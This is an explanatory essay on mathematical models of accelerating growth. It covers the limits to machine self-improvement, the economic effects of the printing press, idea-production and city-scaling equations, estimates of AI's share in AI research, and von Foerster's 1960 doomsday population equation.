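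As the system becomes more intelligent, it can put more effort into improving itself. If that effort (O) is a tenth of its intelligence (I) each year and the difficulty of improvement (R) stays at 1, intelligence grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. But Benthall points out that R may rise too, because the system finds the easy improvements first. If R rises in proportion to I, the system adds the same amount of intelligence every year. Starting from 1, its first doubling takes 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40.

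To judge how R might behave, Benthall looks at prediction, which almost every other intellectual task requires. He models a predictor with Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The prior, P(H), is how likely the predictor thought a hypothesis was before seeing the data. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely the data are across all the hypotheses. The rule combines these into P(H|D), the probability of the hypothesis given the data. A predictor can get better at this in only a few ways, and Benthall finds a limit to most of them.

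| Way to predict better | Limit |
|---|---|
| Calculate more accurately | nothing is more accurate than the exact answer |
| Calculate faster | the speed of the hardware |
| Start from a better prior | without data, the predictor has no grounds for changing it |
| Collect better data | no fixed limit, but the predictor has to get the data from the world |

A program that can change only its own code will therefore run out of improvements. To keep improving, it must then find faster hardware and more data. If these become harder to get, R rises and growth slows. Benthall says this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. Also, a limit slows a system only when it gets near that limit, and the table doesn't show how far today's programs are from perfect calculation.

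The argument is weaker still against a civilization, because civilization makes its own hardware and collects its own data. People build chip factories, telescopes and particle accelerators, and they use the results to build better ones. Benthall places hardware and data outside a lone program, but they are inside the combined system that Tyler has in mind. They still take money and time to produce. If doctors need five years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks, a cleverer analyst can't find out in one. Measurements of this kind set a minimum time for some cycles of improvement.

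### Improvement without a common goal

Good's designers set out to make better designers. Bostrom, in Benthall's summary, expects any intelligent system to seek more intelligence as a means to its other goals. Civilization is hard to describe this way, because nobody has shown that it has goals apart from those of its members. Some people might therefore refuse to say that it improves itself.

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks that very high collective intelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligent because they can do things no individual could. One of his examples is kaizen, a way of running factories that spread in Japan after the Second World War. Managers gave workers on the line carefully chosen information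 about the whole production process, and the workers became better at improving their own part of it. This better method of discovery was introduced by a company with a clear purpose, which could choose what its workers needed to know. Nobody is in a position to make that choice for civilization as a whole.

Other improvements don't require such a choice. Universities spread across Europe because rulers, churches and cities each wanted educated people, and scholars at these universities could then build on one another's work. Evans and colleagues go further and treat conflict as a resource. They compare a good system of AI agents to a courtroom, where the prosecution and defence want opposite verdicts and the fixed roles of judge, lawyer and jury turn their dispute into a decision. In this way, a society can become better at discovery even if its members disagree about what to discover.

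The lack of a common goal has drawbacks. When a firm pays for research, its rivals learn from the results. This lets the whole civilization share the improvement, but the firm can't keep all the benefit, so it will often spend less on research than would be best for everyone. Some improvements also cancel out, as when two countries in an arms race both become much better at research without either becoming safer. Their capabilities have still risen, which is what a takeoff requires, even if few of their citizens would call the result an improvement.

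### Printing presses and the growth of cities

Printing is one of the best-documented improvements in methods of discovery, few of which have left a record that researchers can test. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Historians rank printing among the great revolutions in intellectual life, but economists had found no trace of its effects in national productivity or income. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead, comparing the later growth of 205 European cities that had a press by 1500 with that of similar cities that had none.

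He measured growth by population because there are no income figures for individual cities. Deaths outnumbered births in European cities of the time, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, and its growth therefore suggests that it offered good wages or opportunities. The comparison allowed for each city's size, country, political status and protection of property, and for whether it had a university, port or river.

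| Period | Extra growth of cities with an early press (log points) | Standard error | How much larger than otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.07 | 0.08 | not clearly different |
| 1500–1600 | 0.19 | 0.06 | about 20% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.26 | 0.08 | about 30% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.30 | 0.09 | about 35% |

Most of these cities got their presses in the last decades of the fifteenth century, and they had not grown noticeably faster than the others during that century. This is some evidence that printers didn't simply choose cities that were already growing quickly. Chance also played a part in where printers settled. Some wandered from town to town looking for a backer, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500.

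Printers might still have chosen promising cities for reasons that aren't in the data, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz. The method for casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had learned it from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, but before printing they had been neither larger nor faster-growing than cities further away. If distance from Mainz affected later growth only through printing, it can be used as an instrumental variable, which separates the effect of a press from the effect of printers choosing promising cities. The estimated effect for 1500–1600 was much larger with this method, at 0.58 log points, which means a city with a press ended the century nearly 80% larger than it would have been without one.

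That estimate has a standard error of 0.29, so it is compatible with anything from about 1% to more than 200%. Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effects. But some of those estimates were absurd (−14.25 log points for Paris), which suggests that distance from these cities barely predicted which cities had a press. These tests had little chance of producing a significant result, so their failure to do so does little to confirm the Mainz estimate.

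Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, criticises using distance to estimate the effects of printing. Historical data cast doubt on the assumption that distance decided who had access to printing, and in placebo tests and simulations, measures of distance often seemed to matter when they didn't. Craftsmen's skills may also explain some of the growth attributed to the press. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, probably because clocks and presses required similar skills. The lack of extra growth before 1500 counts against this explanation, unless the skills only became valuable later.

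The simpler estimate of about 20% is therefore safer, but the effect differed greatly between ports and other cities. In a smaller set of cities with complete records, ports with an early press grew to about four times the size they would otherwise have reached by 1600. This result rests on only 16 printing ports, and the effect is so large that something else was probably helping them too. In cities without a port, the effect was small and could have been zero.

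Dittmar attributes the ports' advantage to what merchants learned from books. From the 1480s, printers produced hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping, exchange rates and commercial law, which were most useful to people in long-distance trade. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, so living near a printer was an advantage. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities grew more where printers produced more material for business education.

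Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of the growth of European cities from 1500 to 1600. This assumes that presses in some cities did not slow the growth of others, and he offers some evidence for that assumption. But cities grew by attracting migrants, and some who moved to a city with a press may otherwise have moved to a city without one. If that happened often, printing changed which cities people lived in more than how many people lived in cities.

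Even a reliable figure for city growth would only indirectly test whether printing made people better at discovery. Learning double-entry bookkeeping from a manual can make a merchant richer without making anyone more inventive. Dittmar thinks that printing probably did less to spread industrial inventions, which travelled mainly with skilled workers. Printed books did help spread knowledge of how to print, and the first published instructions for casting type appeared in one in 1540. But the technology itself hardly changed between 1500 and 1800.

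The timing of the growth fits a burst better than a lasting acceleration. In the cities with complete records, those with an early press grew 0.34 log points more than the others between 1500 and 1600. In the next two centuries the differences were only 0.13 and 0.19, and neither is clearly different from zero. This resembles the imaginary town, where a single better method raised growth for a time. The decline may also have come from other cities getting presses, which would shrink the early adopters' growth advantage even if printing kept helping everyone.

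War is another explanation, and printing contributed to that too. Protestant reformers spread their ideas through cheap pamphlets, and the religious conflicts that followed emptied some of the cities where printing had flourished. During the Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648), the output of German presses fell by roughly 80%.

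## Models of growth that speeds itself up

Printing gave some European cities a burst of growth, but in Kremer's model growth keeps speeding up because more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. Two short equations describe this loop.

### People and technology

Let T be the level of technology, measured by how much food people can get from the land, and N the number of people. The first equation is

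N = bT

where b is the number of people that one unit of technology can feed. This assumes that the amount of land is fixed and that people keep having children until food runs short, so a better plough produces more people rather than richer ones. It also assumes that the population catches up immediately.

The second equation gives the speed of invention:

dT/dt = cNT

Here c is the fraction by which one person improves technology in a year. The equation assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, no matter how many others are trying, and that everyone can use an invention as soon as it exists. It also assumes that inventions improve technology by a percentage, so the same number of people add twice as much when technology is twice as advanced.

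Replacing N with bT gives

dT/dt = bcT²

which has a growth exponent of 2. Suppose 10 million people improve technology by 0.1% a year. Once there are 20 million of them, they improve it by 0.2% a year, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Heylighen uses a version by Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues, which follows world population closely up to 1962. It drops the assumption that population catches up immediately:

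dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

Population now grows fast when it is far below bT, the number the land can feed, and stops growing when it reaches that number. This delay does not prevent the acceleration. Technology grows at the rate cN and population at the rate a(bT − N), and the two rates are equal when population is a/(a + c) of the number the land can feed. Population always moves towards that fraction. If a is nine times c, for example, population settles at 90% of the number the land can feed and rises in step with technology, so the exponent is still 2.

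Real populations can't grow as fast as these equations eventually require. Even where families are large and most children survive, natural increase rarely exceeds about 4% a year. The loop would therefore have changed once technology began to improve faster than that, but it changed earlier because people began to have fewer children than they could feed.

### A more general equation for ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation for invention in 1995:

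dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make only 1.68 times as many discoveries, perhaps because some work on the same thing. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if existing knowledge helps, as algebra helps a physicist, and negative if the easy discoveries have been made and the rest take more work.

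Suppose first that population follows technology, as in the farming loop, and that a fixed share of people do research. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

Growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ + φ is greater than 1. Kremer's loop has λ = 1 and φ = 1, but when λ is 1, any φ above zero is enough.

Now suppose that something else determines the number of researchers, which grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate of ideas is

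g = δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, a larger stock of ideas lowers this rate and a larger number of researchers raises it. The rate stays the same only if the two effects cancel, which happens when λn = (1 − φ)g. In the long run, therefore,

g = λn / (1 − φ)

If the stock of ideas grows faster than its steady rate, the number of researchers can't keep pace with it, and its growth slows. If it grows more slowly than that, its growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles at the steady rate, and a government that doubled the number of researchers once would raise growth only temporarily.

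| λ | φ | If the number of researchers follows technology | If the number of researchers grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite in finite time (exponent 2) | growth rate keeps rising, but never becomes infinite |
| 1 | 0.5 | infinite in finite time (exponent 1.5) | settles at 2% a year |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | steady percentage growth (exponent 1) | settles at 1% a year |
| 1 | −0.5 | growth rate falls (exponent 0.5) | settles at 0.67% a year |

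Jones had evidence against a φ of 1. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. If φ and λ were both 1, economic growth should have become about five times as fast, but it did not speed up.

### What falling birth rates changed

The same value of φ can produce runaway or steady growth, depending on what determines the number of researchers. When families have as many children as they can feed, better technology leads to more researchers, and the growth exponent is λ + φ. When parents choose smaller families for other reasons, the exponent is only φ. If λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, this change lowers a society's exponent from 1.5 to 0.5, even though its people are as inventive as before.

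World population grew by just over 2% a year in the 1960s and now grows by less than 1%. Women had about five children on average then and have fewer than two and a half now, even though farms produce far more food per person. In 2024 the United Nations expected the total to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Heylighen attributes the change to safer lives. Where many children die, parents do best by having a lot of them, but where nearly all survive, parents do better by investing more in each. He thinks the loop may have continued in a different form, with better health and schooling making each person more inventive instead of adding more people. This probably happened in the twentieth century. But neither the years people spend in school nor the share of people who do research can rise forever. Unless people can keep becoming more inventive indefinitely, these gains only postpone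 the slowdown.

Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) extends the argument to a population that shrinks for ever. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level. With φ below 1, a finite amount of work produces a finite amount of knowledge, so progress eventually stops. Birth rates could recover, and for some decades countries such as India could train many more scientists even as the world's population levelled off.

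### Ideas are getting harder to find

Growth has stayed fairly steady in rich countries mainly because they have kept adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures this using research productivity, which is the growth rate that research achieves divided by the amount of research. The paper calculates the amount of research by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that it also covers laboratories and equipment.

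Across the American economy, the amount of research rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research every 13 years to keep growth constant.

The total number of researchers could grow without any more of them working on each product, if research now covers many more products. Bloom and his colleagues therefore looked at individual products too. Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

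A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a recent one added billions. Each researcher now adds far more transistors but raises the count by a smaller percentage, and only the percentage matters for a takeoff.

With λ set to 1, φ is about −2.1 for the whole economy and about 0.8 for chips. At the whole-economy value, research growing by 5% a year would support long-run growth of about 1.6%.

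The figure for the whole economy does not rule out a runaway in farming times, because A in that figure is a different quantity from T in the farming loop. A, as Bloom and his colleagues measured it, is how much output people get from given amounts of labour and equipment, while T is the number of people the land can feed. If land earns a third of farm income, each 1% rise in output per unit of labour and land eventually supports about 3% more people. The exponent is then 3λ + φ, or 0.9 with their figures, which is just too low for acceleration. If land earns a quarter, the exponent is 4λ + φ, or 1.9, which is high enough. The twentieth-century value of φ may also be a very poor guide to progress in early farming technology.

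### Cities that must innovate faster and faster

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and three colleagues found another possible source of acceleration in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007). They compared cities of different sizes using the equation

Y = Y₀·N^β

where Y is a city's total output, N its population and Y₀ a constant. If β is 1, a city twice as large produces twice as much. If β is 1.15, it produces 2.22 times as much, or 11% more per person. Their explanation is that people in larger cities meet more people and so exchange more ideas.

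| Quantity | Place and date | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | United States, 2002 | 1.12 |
| Economic output | Germany, 2003 | 1.13 |
| Economic output | China, 2002 | 1.15 |
| Economic output | European Union, 1999–2003 | 1.26 |
| New patents | United States, 2001 | 1.27 |
| Jobs in private research | United States, 2002 | 1.34 |
| Homes | United States, 1990 | 1.00 |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 |
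| Petrol stations | United States, 2001 | 0.77 |

Bettencourt and his colleagues then assumed that a city spends its output on maintaining its present inhabitants and adding new ones. If R is the yearly cost of maintaining a person and E the cost of adding one, then

dN/dt = (Y₀·N^β − R·N) / E

With β below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the output and the city stops growing, as an animal does. With β above 1, a city whose output exceeds its maintenance needs grows faster and faster, and in the model its population becomes infinite at a finite date. Real cities run short of money, space or people first, so the model implies that growth will stall or collapse unless a major innovation changes the constants and restarts the process.

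Each restart gives the city, which is now larger, less time before the next singularity. If maintenance is left out, that time is proportional to N^(1−β), so with β at 1.15, a city ten times as large has only 71% as long. If a city grows tenfold between innovations and the first interval is 100 years, the next ones are 71, 50 and 35 years, and all the intervals add up to about 340 years. Postponement is therefore not a final solution, as *Save 2050* puts it. Some astrobiologists have extended this pattern to whole planets, whose civilizations might burn out.

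The model doesn't explain where the innovations come from or why they should arrive in time. Bettencourt and his colleagues showed that New York's population has grown in shorter and shorter spurts, roughly as they predicted, but a single city is weak evidence for the model.

The exponent is uncertain. The German figure comes from only 37 cities and is compatible with anything from 1.03 to 1.23. At the low end, doubling a city's population raises output per person by only 2%, and the singularity takes nearly eight times as long to arrive as at the high end.

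Estimates of β also depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and her colleagues drew city boundaries in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Most of their measures, including income, rose roughly in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used, and where β differed from 1, its value often changed with the boundary. Defenders of the theory answer that a city is a shared labour market, so a boundary that separates offices from the suburbs where the staff live gives the wrong result. But boundaries based on commuting did not produce the expected exponent in England and Wales either.

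The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a different objection in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011). A graph of total output against population will always look impressive, because large cities have more of almost everything. He found that the size of American cities predicted their output per person poorly, and that their mix of industries explained much of the difference.

The table also gives reason to doubt that large cities make researchers more inventive. Patents rise with city size to the power 1.27, but research jobs rise faster. Large American cities have more patents per person because they have more researchers per person, and patents per researcher do not increase with city size. Some of those researchers would have invented things elsewhere. A city can grow by attracting talented people from the countryside, but the world as a whole can't grow this way. The urban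 exponent comes from comparing cities at one date, so it can't be used as the growth exponent of a civilization over time without further evidence.

### Machines that do research

Falling birth rates stopped better technology from producing more researchers, but machines that do research could restore that link. People could build more of these machines whenever they could afford the chips and electricity, without the twenty years it takes a human researcher to grow up. L would again depend on A, and λ would return to the exponent.

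Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling also halves the time they need for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Hutter remarks that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would then imply its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown usually expected.

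Harder problems alone would not stop this process. Chip research became about 18 times as demanding over some 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the last. A program that thinks twice as fast after each doubling would still finish the next in 57% of the time the last one took, and all the doublings together would take less than five years. With the φ of −2.1 for the whole economy, though, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

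The larger difficulty is that even a faster program must wait for factories and tests. Hutter also expects physics to limit computing, though at a level so high that reaching it would still transform the world. He adds that members of a simulated society would notice no change if the whole society sped up uniformly, so thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, models the point at which machines take over. While human engineers of fixed intelligence I design the machines, the machines' intelligence A grows exponentially:

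dA/dt = kIA

Once machine intelligence, A, reaches human intelligence, I, the machines replace the engineers, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures intelligence by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and supposes that people are 100 times as intelligent as today's machines. The machines then catch up in about ten years, and their intelligence becomes infinite just over two years later. Assuming that people are 1,000 times as intelligent instead delays both events by only about five years.

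The result depends on how much a better engineer helps. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, A still grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. The model also assumes that past progress in processors came from engineers of constant ability, without counting how many there were. Bloom and his colleagues found that the number of engineers had to rise 18-fold, so k was in effect falling throughout. A model that includes this could still give a singularity, but only if the machines' contribution more than made up for the growing difficulty.

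### How strong the feedback is now

Companies that develop AI already use it in their own research, so economists can try to measure the restored loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from Jones's equation and uses A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms make more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms.

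They ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, then 4.5 points roughly double effort, which doubles efficiency again, and the loop just sustains itself.

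The effect of each point on research is the least certain part. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's 2026 model, scores 16 points more than the company's February 2025 model. At the time of the earlier model, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by about half rather than doubling it, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

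This conclusion could easily change in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only one part of research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how quickly algorithms have improved:

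| Assumption | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead | 18% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead | 7% |
| Efficiency triples, but research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates of efficiency growing 2.5-fold and tenfold, but the fivefold growth in effort is only an illustration. With the tenfold estimate, even 9% a point would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

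Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one by 99%. The other stage still costs as much as before, so the total cost falls by just under half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low fruit.

METR tested this on a contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to the technology site The Decoder, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 each for computing, and they made only small improvements. But a program that people have spent years refining is hard to improve, and AI might do better on newer problems.

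In another loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, much as better ploughs once fed more people. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop already obvious within individual companies, but the need for chip factories, electricity and data-centre sites can limit it. They note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

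Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's research AI carries out and how closely people oversee the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own published estimate, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

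Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as messages between staff, and nobody outside the company has reproduced it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that there is no standard method and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of work done by AI. More importantly, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

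Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Even a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point, less than half of what the engineers' own reports suggest.

In November 2026 METR published a review based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further. Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication, including what was driving the speed-up, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to tell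 how much of the speed-up came from AI. More people and chips could explain much of it, since staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

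## Testing the models against population and output records

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois used the history of world population to put a date on infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from an idea close to Kremer's. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. But people can talk to one another and form coalitions, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the resulting curve to 24 published estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958:

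N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the date. The curve has a growth exponent of 2.01, almost the same as Kremer's. On this curve, the population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

### How the doomsday equation did

The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%. The table compares it with Kremer's figures up to 1970 and United Nations figures after that.

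| Date | Population by the formula | Estimated population | Yearly growth by the formula | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million | 0.19% | 0.25% |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion | 1.3% | 1.8% |
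| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | about 1% |
| November 2025 | 179 billion | 8.2 billion | 99% | under 1% |

From 1750 to 1970, the formula is never off by more than about 11%. For the year 1 it is 44% too low, so the close fit over two thousand years depended partly on the choice of early estimates.

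Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But Charlemagne had no figure for the world's population. Twentieth-century scholars estimated the population of his time, and they already knew how many people were alive later.

The equation's forecasts for the years after 1960 are better evidence, because it was published before those populations could be counted. *Science* printed letters calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an anniversary essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the equation was more accurate than the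 standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population didn't fall behind the formula until around 1993, about halfway between 1960 and the predicted date in 2026.

The world population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, while the rate in von Foerster's formula kept rising and overtook it in the mid-1970s. The actual population stayed ahead of the formula's for almost twenty more years because it had started ahead. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". By 2002 the formula required growth of 4% a year, which is about the most that large families can produce.

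About 8.3 billion people were alive on von Foerster's doomsday date. Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace that day to discuss whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* reports that some of them cited acid rain and the ozone layer as examples of warnings that worked. Von Foerster's warning probably did not work that way. Fear of overpopulation shaped some policies, most harshly in China, but birth rates also fell in countries without such policies. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev points to surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

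It is still unclear how seriously von Foerster meant his doomsday prediction. He had trained as a magician, but he also wrote a withering reply to one critical letter before learning that the letter was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern reports this in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, drawing on von Foerster's papers.

In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Ediev and Birchenall agree that von Foerster's model fits the period from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century remarkably well. Ediev thinks the fit may reflect a real feedback in which more people produced more knowledge, even though it could not sustain the acceleration forever. Birchenall stresses that von Foerster turned a passing phase into a universal law. He adds that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

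Kremer's figures show why that forecast would have failed. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 BC and 200 BC, then by 0.1% or less a year in every period until AD 1000. Either the feedback between population and ideas stopped working for those 1,200 years, or it was too weak to outweigh plagues and wars.

### Kremer's regression

Kremer followed von Foerster's approach but extended the record back to one million BC. He divided it into 37 periods, plotted the population growth rate in each against the population at its start, and fitted a straight line by regression. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. It predicted near-zero growth at near-zero population, as his model requires.

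This result comes mostly from the 16 of the 37 periods that begin in 1500 or later, which include all the large populations and nearly all the fast growth. In the 21 periods that end by 1500, the same calculation gives a slope of 0.12 percentage points per billion people, and population accounts for only about 6% of the variation. This doesn't refute Kremer, since a plague can easily hide a weak effect in a period of a century or two, but the 92% is poor evidence about the ten thousand years between the start of farming and industrialization.

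The line also fails for large populations. It implies that today's population should grow by more than 4% a year, but Kremer's graph already showed growth levelling off in the 1970s and 1980s. He addresses this in a fuller version of the model, in which people eventually have fewer children as they get richer.

He also shows that quite different assumptions about invention lead to similar curves. If each discovery adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. An eightfold rise in population would then make growth four times as fast instead of eight. Growth still accelerates, and with figures this rough it would be hard to tell which assumption is right.

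### A bend or a smooth curve

Accelerating growth can look the same as a few sudden changes of speed. Suppose we know the population of an island at only four dates: 1 million in year 0, 2 million in 500, 4 million in 750 and 8 million in 875. One explanation is a hyperbola, the curve for a growth exponent of 2:

N = 1,000 / (1,000 − t) million

Another is that the population doubled every 500 years until about 667, when something happened, and has doubled every 125 years since.

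| Year | One hyperbola (millions) | Two exponentials (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 | 2 |
| 667 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 750 | 4 | 4 |
| 875 | 8 | 8 |
| 950 | 20 | 12 |
| 1000 | infinite | 16 |

Both curves pass exactly through all four points. Between those dates they differ by at most about a fifth, which is less than historians disagree about many ancient populations. After 875 they separate quickly. The hyperbola has one advantage in needing only two adjustable numbers, while the joined exponentials need four (a starting size, two speeds and the date of the change) and could fit almost any four points. But a simpler equation is not always the true one, and testing both curves against more dates would be a better way to decide between them.

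A regression like Kremer's also would not distinguish two successive exponentials from a growth rate that rises steadily with population. The island's population grows slowly in the first era, when it is small, and quickly in the second, when it is large. The regression would therefore find that the growth rate rises with population, even though the rate is constant within each era.

Robin Hanson thinks the record consists of successive eras of exponential growth. Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of world output with three exponential "growth modes", which he called hunting, farming and industry, with gradual transitions between them.

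| Mode | Time for output to double | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

Each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double in days or weeks, and Hanson thought the pattern was weak evidence that a new mode might arrive within a century. But there have been only two transitions, too few to establish the size or timing of the next. The number of modes is also uncertain, because a sum of four exponentials fitted the data well too.

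No one has yet observed the growth rate in the last row of the table. Hanson's fit treats the twentieth century as a mixture of farming and industry, with industry taking over around now, so world growth should have been climbing towards 11% a year. It has averaged between 3% and 4% since 2000.

If a population follows a hyperbola, one divided by the population falls in a straight line over time, so a change in the growth pattern appears as a bend in that line. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) recommends this plot because a hyperbola on an ordinary graph looks like a slow part joined to a fast part, which has misled many people into explaining a break that isn't there. The shape of the ordinary curve alone is therefore not good evidence of an industrial revolution.

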